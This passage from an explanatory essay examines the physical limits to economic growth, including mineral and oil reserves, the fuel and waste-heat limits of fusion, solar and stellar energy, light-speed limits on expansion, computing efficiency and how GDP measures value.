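Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and can recover roughly another 1,500 billion. About a third of the oil used so far, some 500 billion barrels, went into building today's factories, homes and roads. Doubling the stock of buildings and roads would take another 500 billion barrels, or 700 to 1,000 billion including fuel for transport and heating in the meantime. A second doubling would take a further 1,000 billion for construction alone. Construction for the two doublings would therefore use all the recoverable oil, leaving none for transport or heating.

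Oil shale might extend the oil supply enough to support an economy five times as large, at three to five times the present capital cost per barrel. Natural gas would last a little over three doublings, because people have used only 16% of it. The same method gives five or six doublings for coal, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

### Metals and land for solar power

Unlike burned oil, old metal can be melted down and reused. Binder calculated how much of each element the thin-film solar system from the previous section would contain at different sizes. Comparing these amounts with known reserves shows how large a system each element's reserves could supply.

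| What runs out | Power supply it allows | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium reserves | 60 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine reserves | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin reserves | 490 TW | 4.8 |
| Nickel reserves | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper reserves | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |
| Iron ore reserves | 3,200 TW | 7.5 |
| Land | 6,000 TW | 8.4 |

Binder's own round figure for caesium and iodine is 100 TW, or 2.5 doublings. The last row assumes that solar film covers all land, including fields, forests and ice sheets. Covering a tenth of the land would allow 600 TW, or 5.1 doublings. The film lasts only a year, so a solar field of constant size would need as much new material each year as it took to build, unless its owners recycled the old film.

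Reserves are only what miners could extract at a profit today, so running out of them would not mean running out of metal. Resources also include deposits that may become profitable later, and some that geologists only expect to find. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) describes reserves as the working inventory of mining companies, which develop them only as far as their business requires. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes.

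Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts identified copper resources at 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered ones at 3.5 billion. Together they would supply almost enough copper to cover all land with Binder's system.

Copper could still run short much sooner, because the rest of the economy uses far more of it than the solar film would. Binder's system needs 16 million tonnes at today's scale, while people have already mined about 800 million, nearly all of which is still in use. If wiring, motors and plumbing grew in proportion to the economy, all the copper that geologists know of or expect to find would support an economy seven times today's size, or 2.8 doublings. Average ore grades have also fallen, from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, and Binder expects 0.15% in an economy ten times as large. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains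 of ore, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Long before that, most users would switch to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium motors are about 30% larger. Optical fibre already replaces copper in telecommunications, and plastic replaces it in water pipes.

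Iodine has few good substitutes, but the oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes of it, according to *Iodine* (Schnebele 2026). A 100 TW solar power system would need nine million tonnes, the amount in about 0.01% of all seawater. Certain seaweeds concentrate iodine and were a major commercial source of it until 1959.

Caesium is harder to replace. Tuck (2026), in *Cesium*, puts reserves at less than 200,000 tonnes and notes that rubidium, the closest substitute, is no easier to obtain. But the United States uses only a few tonnes of caesium chemicals a year, so mining companies have had little reason to look for more. Binder also thinks engineers could design the solar film without caesium.

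Poorer ores raise costs, but they slow growth only a little. Halving the grade doubles the rock that miners must process but doesn't change the cost of smelting. Binder estimates that the capital needed per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc would rise two- to threefold over the first several doublings. But mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for investment, and iron, the metal a fast-growing economy needs most, hardly becomes scarcer. The maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week.

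### Why 25 billion years of fuel could last 34 years

The largest store of fuel on Earth is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater. Fusion reactors, which companies are still trying to commercialise, would release energy by joining deuterium nuclei. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans hold enough deuterium for 15.8 trillion EJ. At today's rate of energy use, that would last 25 billion years.

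If energy use grows at a rate r, the fuel lasts

years = ln(1 + r × fuel / present yearly use) / r

At 3% growth, this gives 680 years, or 29 doublings. If energy use doubles every year, the fuel is gone after 34 years.

When energy use grows exponentially, each doubling period uses about as much fuel as all earlier periods combined. A fuel stock twice as large therefore lasts only one doubling longer, and a stock a thousand times as large only ten. Ten doublings take 230 years at 3% growth, or ten years if energy use doubles annually.

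By Nachtrieb and Smith's other figures, all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 115 years at 3% growth. The deuterium holds about 25 million times as much energy but would last only six times as long. For the same reason, errors in such estimates hardly matter. If the true amount of deuterium were half as large, the economy would lose one doubling.

### How much heat the Earth can shed

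Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, however efficiently they use it. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, human heat production would be comparable to the Sun's contribution to the Earth's heat in less than two hundred years.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the resulting temperature. A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which scientists measure in kelvins (K) above absolute zero. At a steady temperature T₀, the Earth radiates as much as it absorbs:

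absorbed sunlight = c·T₀⁴

Here c is a constant that combines the Earth's surface area with the effect of its atmosphere. If people add heat from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, the temperature rises to T, where

absorbed sunlight + added heat = c·T⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes c:

added heat / absorbed sunlight = (T/T₀)⁴ − 1

The Earth receives 5.47 million EJ of sunlight a year, reflects about 30% and absorbs the remaining 3.83 million EJ, or about 6,050 times present energy use. The number of doublings before the Earth reaches temperature T is therefore

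doublings = log₂(6,050 × [(T/T₀)⁴ − 1])

Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit at 373 K, the boiling point of water, and get 14.4 doublings. That figure corresponds to a starting temperature of 255 K, the Earth's temperature as seen from space. Greenhouse gases keep the surface warmer, at about 288 K, and starting from there gives 13.4 doublings.

People could not survive anywhere near that limit, as *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses lower thresholds from research on heat stress, ecosystems and planetary climates. The table applies the formula to these thresholds and to added heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight.

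| Warming from waste heat | Consequence | Energy use (today = 1) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 °C | Added heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 61 | 5.9 |
| 6 °C | Biodiversity may collapse worldwide | 520 | 9.0 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become uninhabitable for people | 1,070 | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | The Earth may begin to lose its water to space | 4,400 | 12.1 |
| 85 °C | The average surface temperature reaches 100 °C | 11,000 | 13.4 |

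The 1% threshold is a reasonable guide to what people might tolerate. It means 2.4 watts of extra heat per square metre, slightly less than the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam give for the present human-made greenhouse effect. Waste heat today is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Warming from waste heat would add to warming from greenhouse gases, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would increase it. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

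Sunshades could offset additional waste heat by blocking an equal amount of sunlight. Even if they blocked all of it, the Earth at its present temperature could shed only as much heat as it now absorbs from the Sun, which would allow 12.6 doublings.

Heat would therefore stop the growth of fusion power on Earth long before the fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate a world that uses up its deuterium by 2200, with energy use for AI growing by 15% a year. By their formulas, energy use at that growth rate would by then be more than 100,000 times the boiling limit.

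The warning that the Earth could reach boiling point in 67 years assumes that all energy use immediately starts growing by 15% a year, the recent rate for AI. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Even growing by 15% a year, it would take 28 years to use as much electricity as the whole world did in 2024.

### How much heat solar power adds

Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. The electricity turns into heat when people use it, but without the panel, much of the same sunlight would have heated the ground. Extra heat arises only if the panel reflects less light than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam derive

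extra heat = captured sunlight × (A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ)

where A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects without panels and Aₚ is the share that the panels reflect. If A is 0.3 and the panels are perfectly black, the extra heat is 30% of the captured energy. If the panels also turned all of that energy into electricity, solar power would allow 1.7 more doublings than fusion for the same amount of warming.

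Real panels have a smaller advantage because they turn only part of the sunlight into electricity, about a fifth for Binder's film. If the film were black and covered ground that had reflected 30% of the light, it would add 1.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity. A fusion or fission plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity releases 2.5 units in total. For the same heat, solar power would therefore allow less than one more doubling of electricity use than nuclear power. Panels over forests and oceans have a much larger advantage because those surfaces are already dark, so the panels add little heat. Panels in bright deserts could also add less heat by reflecting the wavelengths they cannot use.

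Covering all land with black film would warm the Earth by about 5 °C before feedbacks, assuming the land previously reflected 30% of sunlight. Reaching the land limit of 8.4 doublings would therefore also warm the Earth unless the panels were carefully designed.

All the sunlight reaching the Earth would support 13.1 doublings. It carries about 29 times as much power as Binder's film could deliver from all land, because land makes up only 29% of the Earth's surface, air and clouds stop about 40% of the light even at sunny sites, and the film converts a fifth of the rest. If the Earth captured all this sunlight and reflected none, it would be about 27 °C hotter by Balbi and Lingam's formula.

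Importing more power from solar panels in space would not avoid the problem, because all of that energy would end up as additional heat on Earth. Beyond six to nine doublings, most of the growth in energy use would have to happen away from the Earth.

### Using the whole Sun

The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Capturing all of the Sun's light would allow 44 doublings from today, 31 more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth would allow. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine the collectors as a swarm of separate satellites, since a solid shell would be unstable.

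The Solar System has enough material for very thin collectors. If they weighed 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's film, a complete layer at the Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about 2.8 × 10²² kilograms, a little over a third of the mass of the Moon. Binder's film is not designed for space, so this figure only indicates the scale. At an efficiency of 20%, the swarm would deliver a fifth of the Sun's output, which allows 2.3 fewer doublings than the full output would.

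The time needed to reach these limits depends almost entirely on the doubling time. US energy use grew by about 2.9% a year from 1650 onwards, according to Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), so 3% is a useful benchmark. The last column uses the hyperbolic path from the first section, with B = 0.5 and a first doubling of 20 years.

| Limit | Doublings | At 3% growth | At one doubling a year | On the hyperbolic path |
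|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 5.9 | 137 years | 6 years | 59 years |
| Binder's solar film on all land | 8.4 | 194 years | 8 years | 65 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13.1 | 302 years | 13 years | 67.6 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44.1 | 1,020 years | 44 years | 68.3 years |

Energy use takes 300 years to double thirteen times at 3% annual growth, but only 13 years if it doubles every year. UC San Diego reports similar results from the physicist Tom Murphy. If energy use rose tenfold each century, after 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and after 1,300 years it would exceed the Sun's whole output.

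On the hyperbolic path, the economy would need the Sun's entire power output about eight minutes before the singularity. The last 31 doublings before that point would take less than nine months.

### Why growth must slow down among the stars

To keep growing after that, the economy would need the energy of other stars. If settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, they would reach every star within t light years after t years. The number of stars within reach grows with the volume of that sphere:

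stars within reach ∝ t³

An economy whose size is proportional to the cube of time t has a growth rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Each doubling takes 2^(1/3) (about 1.26) times as long as the one before. In hyperbolic growth models, this corresponds to a scale exponent B of −⅓, so the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger.

The economy can keep growing at a constant rate g only while its frontier moves more slowly than light. The frontier of a sphere of radius R has to move at g·R/3, which reaches the speed of light when R is 3/g light years. The table combines this distance with Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of how much starlight a given volume of space contains.

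| Growth before the limit | Distance at which the frontier reaches light speed | Doublings from today | Time for the next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 300 light years | 63 | 2,700 years |
| 3% a year | 100 light years | 58 | 910 years |
| One doubling a year | 4.3 light years | 45 | 39 years |

Because the nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, an economy that doubled every year would have to slow down almost as soon as it was using all of the Sun's output. These figures also assume that settlers travel at light speed and capture each star's output as soon as they arrive. At a tenth of light speed, the distances at which growth must slow are ten times shorter, and the economy completes ten fewer doublings before slowing. If it doubled annually, it would have to slow down before it reached another star.

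McInnes described this limit in 2002 and called it the "light cage". He found that with 1% growth and a starting sphere the size of the Earth, it takes effect at 300 light years after about 8,000 years, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). Nachtrieb and Smith's formula gives the same distance but only about 4,400 years, because they count starlight instead of the volume of space. For population growth of 2% a year, *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) puts the date between 2900 and 3400.

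According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes expected that either society would collapse or people would agree to limit their numbers. The geometry alone requires neither, because an economy that adjusts to lengthening doubling times can keep expanding. Beyond about a thousand light years, however, it would start to run out of stars above and below the Milky Way's disc, and growth would slow even more.

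## Whether value can grow when energy and matter do not

The limits in the previous section apply to energy and matter, but GDP measures the value of what people buy. GDP could keep growing on a fixed energy supply if people kept getting more value from each unit of energy, as they have so far. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, finds that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.1% a year, a rate that doubles the output from a given amount of energy in 63 years. This decline accounts for about a third of economic growth, and rising energy use accounts for the rest.

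Most physical work has little room left for such savings, though computing has a great deal. Nobody knows how much value people could get from a given amount of matter. In an economy that changes very fast, GDP may also be a poor measure of output.

### If physical activity stops growing

Murphy imagines that physical activity stops growing when it makes up half of the economy. The other half consists of activities such as counselling and trading art, which need few resources. If total output keeps growing by 2.3% a year, it will be ten times as large after a century, and physical activity will make up only 5% of it. After two centuries the share will be 0.5%.

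Food, energy and materials would then be almost free, which Murphy considers absurd. People cannot live without them, and if they became cheap enough, one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy therefore expects physical goods to keep some minimum share of the economy, and growth to stop once they reach it. If physical goods start at 50% of the economy and the minimum is 25%, the economy can double once more. If the minimum is 1%, it can double 5.6 times.

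But essential goods can be cheap. Drinking water costs little in most rich countries because its price depends on the value of an extra litre, and people already have enough.

A minimum share of spending on physical goods also does not cap GDP by itself. Murphy's calculation values everything in terms of physical goods, whereas statisticians weight the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending. Suppose physical goods keep 25% of spending and their quantity never changes, while the quantity of services grows by 2% a year. GDP then grows by 1.5% a year without limit. As in the weak-link models, GDP has a ceiling only if services are poor substitutes for goods, in which case the physical share rises towards 100% instead of settling at 25%.

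### From a heat limit to a GDP limit

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, put a number on the ceiling. They fitted a curve to world GDP and energy production from 1960 to 2015 and extended it for centuries:

GDP / GDP in 2017 = 0.928 × (energy / energy in 2017)^1.48

With this exponent, doubling energy use multiplies GDP by about 2.8. Hein and Rudelle assume that growth stops when the Earth is 7 °C warmer than before industrialisation. In their model, greenhouse gases cause either 2 °C or 5 °C of that warming, depending on climate policy, and waste heat can cause the rest. Renewable energy on Earth adds no heat in the model, but competition for land limits it to between 1.2 and 6 times the world's energy use in 2017. Any energy beyond that limit has to come from new sources such as fusion or solar power from space.

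| Climate policy and renewables | New energy sources | Largest GDP (2017 = 1) | Doublings | Date reached at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2030 |
| Strong | No | 14 | 3.8 | 2151 |
| Weak | Yes | 1,784 | 10.8 | 2395 |
| Strong | Yes | 7,003 | 12.8 | 2464 |

In the last row, energy use grows about 420-fold, or 8.7 doublings. The other four doublings come from a 17-fold rise in output per unit of energy. The model thus allows for greater efficiency, but only while energy use is growing.

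The data cannot justify that restriction. Energy use rose and technology improved together between 1960 and 2015, so the curve would fit equally well if the efficiency gains came from better technology rather than from greater energy use. If output per unit of energy kept rising by 1.1% a year after energy use had stopped growing, GDP would still double every 63 years. Hein and Rudelle accept that their limit fails if GDP can decouple from energy use. They know of no fundamental reason why it could not, but find little evidence that it is happening on the scale required.

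### How far efficiency could stretch a fixed energy supply

Thermodynamics limits how efficient many activities can become. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their energy into motion, and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the maximum possible efficiency for white light.

Computers are much further from their limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

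k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. At room temperature, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a basic arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, since it turns two 8-bit numbers into one and discards some intermediate results. One joule could therefore power about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, so their energy efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million.

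Better software could save even more energy. A person's brain uses roughly 10²⁴ operations to learn from childhood to adulthood, while training an AI system of top human ability might take 10²⁹. Matching the brain's efficiency would cut the computation by a factor of 100,000. Davidson and colleagues think software could become about ten million times more efficient than the brain, because brains get little focused teaching and evolution did not find the best learning methods. Their figure is a guess with a wide range.

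| Use of energy | Possible improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | up to 1.25-fold | 0.3 |
| Best iron and aluminium plants | about 2-fold | 1 |
| LED lighting | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Chips of the present type | 200-fold | 7.6 |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | 3-million-fold | 21.5 |
| AI software | 10¹²-fold (10⁹ to 10¹⁵) | 40 (30 to 50) |

Chips and software together could provide about 60 doublings of AI work from the same energy, more than the 44 doublings that would come from capturing the Sun's whole output. Chips might improve further, because Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy.

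But 60 doublings of AI work are not 60 doublings of GDP. Suppose an economy uses half its energy for physical work that can become only twice as efficient, and half for computing whose energy use falls to almost nothing. The same mix of goods and services then takes about a quarter as much energy, so GDP can double twice without using more energy. GDP could come close to 60 doublings only if people spent nearly all their money on things made by computers, such as virtual worlds, and valued them in proportion to the computation behind them.

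### Many world economies per atom

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky (2021) doubts that such experiences could become valuable enough for growth to continue anyway. At 2% a year, the economy would double about 234 times in 8,200 years and grow to 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and even light could not leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. If the economy doubled every month, it would reach this size in about 20 years.

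Faster growth would leave less time to collect the atoms. *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009) had already made a similar argument, estimating that the Solar System contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms. After 189 doublings, an economy confined to the Solar System would have the equivalent of one present-day world economy for every atom.

In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms*, the economist Bryan Caplan answered Hanson by imagining a universe that contains only one person and a perfect virtual reality machine that simulates whatever the person thinks of. If the person finds virtual reality as good as the real thing, Caplan asked, why not call their standard of living infinitely higher than ours? A reader replied that, by this reasoning, Caplan should give up his life for a drug that gave him infinite pleasure for a millisecond.

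Karnofsky accepts that better designs and experiences could add value without using more matter, but thinks continued growth would require implausible amounts of it. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. That year would be worth about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's annual output, which 2% growth would reach in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150 years because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to be 20 billion times better still.

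*This Can Go On, Pt. 2* disputes the link between output and happiness. By its figures, output per person in the United States is about 50 times what it was in the Roman Empire, yet few Americans would accept a 50-in-51 chance of death to avoid living there. A far larger economy therefore need not contain proportionally better experiences. The paper also argues that people have poor intuitions about the distant future. An ancient Egyptian could hardly have imagined what it would mean to produce 150 times as much per person.

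One commenter on the forum version of *This Can't Go On* called the number of atoms a "weak steer" on the limits to growth. Dividing Jeff Bezos's wealth by his 78 organs gives about $3 billion for each, but that figure doesn't show how rich he could become. Value comes from how the parts work together, so an average per part is hard to interpret. In the same discussion, Karnofsky agreed that the argument is an intuition pump, an example that prompts a judgement without proving it.

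Physics provides a firmer limit, because a region of space with a given amount of energy can hold only so much information. Another commenter put the maximum for the Earth at about 10⁷⁵ bits. If an economy of today's size needed only one bit and value rose in proportion to information, the economy could double 249 times. But value need not be proportional to information, since a few well-chosen bits can be worth more than a full hard drive.

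Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that value must be finite even if people keep finding better ways to arrange matter. They assume that brains obey the laws of physics, so people can only value outcomes that a physical brain can represent. Their argument does not show that this limit is near. They estimate that the galaxy could store 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write down a number so large that the economy would have to double about 10¹³⁴ times to reach it.

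Their economic examples are more informative. Suppose settlers immediately turned the galaxy's whole mass into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, each producing as much as today's world economy. Over 100,000 years, the return on everything humanity could invest now would average only 0.1% a year. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, it would average 0.3%. Steady growth of 2% therefore seems very unlikely to last 100,000 years, although the number of atoms does not rule out a few hundred doublings.

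Even a few hundred extra doublings would hardly delay the end of hyperbolic growth, because on the path with B = 0.5, all the doublings beyond the Sun's total output would have to occur in the last eight minutes before the singularity.

### How GDP could miss an explosion

Value is also hard to add up when some goods become abundant much faster than others. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains the problem using the standard formula for growth in real consumption, which has the same weakness as real GDP:

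growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good makes up 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. The formula gives consistent results if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income. But real people buy only so much food, however rich they are. As a good becomes abundant and its price collapses, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, and further increases in its output then add less to growth.

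Trammell gives the example of an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year. As food becomes more plentiful, people spend a rising share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Compared with an economy without the invention, everyone has just as much food, and music as well, yet GDP ends up lower.

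If the string quartets later disappear, GDP falls again, although people now have the same things they would have had if nobody had invented them. Measured GDP therefore depends on the order of events as well as on what people have at the end. Repeating the cycle in reverse would raise measured GDP each time while leaving people with only what they had at the start.

In a more extreme example, every good has its own singularity. Good n becomes free and unlimited at time n, and people can get only a limited benefit from each good. They therefore spend their money on the goods that are next in line. If a good will become free in i years, with i below 1, then

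quantity bought = −ln(i)

growth in quantity = −1/(i·ln i)

weight in spending = −4i·ln(i)

Six months before a good becomes free, its quantity grows at a rate of 2.9 a year. A week before, the rate is 13 a year, but the good's weight in spending has fallen by more than three-quarters. Growth rate times weight is 4 for every good, so GDP grows at a constant rate of 4 a year while the quantity of one good after another becomes infinite. The 4 depends on the example's numbers, but the growth rate would be constant at any pace.

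Digital books are already a partial example. Anyone can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which remain scarce. Trammell tentatively suggests that this mechanism helps explain why growth in the richest economies has been so steady.

GDP can also grow faster when people are worse off, as in Trammell's example, where banning string quartets would raise the growth rate. GDP can grow while physical output stays constant if people get more or better services from the same resources.

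Trammell's forecasts are correspondingly uncertain. If machines can make everything, a natural central case is that GDP could grow as fast as octopuses can multiply, about 250,000-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 days. But the middle half of Trammell's estimates for peak growth runs from a doubling every 2.6 years to one every ten days or so. Trammell also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human contact, will permanently keep GDP's growth rate from rising more than tenfold.

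Physical measures avoid the problem of changing prices. Binder tracks the output of power stations and other utilities because all production needs energy, and Davidson and Hadshar count robots and physical output. Trammell also recommends energy use as a measure of how quickly people use up the universe's resources. But energy use misses improvements in what people do with the energy. If an economy cured every disease without using more power, its measured growth would be zero.

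### What infinite GDP would mean

A finite-time singularity would mean something different under each measure:

| Measure | What would have to become infinite | Whether this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use or physical output | The supply of energy or materials | No |
| GDP at the prices of one fixed year | The quantity of any one good that had a price in that year | Almost, for digital goods, but it would mean little |
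| GDP by the standard formula | The quantity or quality of goods that people still spend much of their money on | Not with finite energy, unless value per unit of energy has no limit |
| Human welfare | The value of people's experiences | Not if Sandberg and Manheim are right about physical brains |

Trammell rejects measuring GDP at fixed prices. If the oceans turned into orange juice, GDP measured this way would be enormous, even though the only real change would be free juice for people near the beach.

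Most of the growth models in earlier sections have a single kind of output, so they do not distinguish between these measures.
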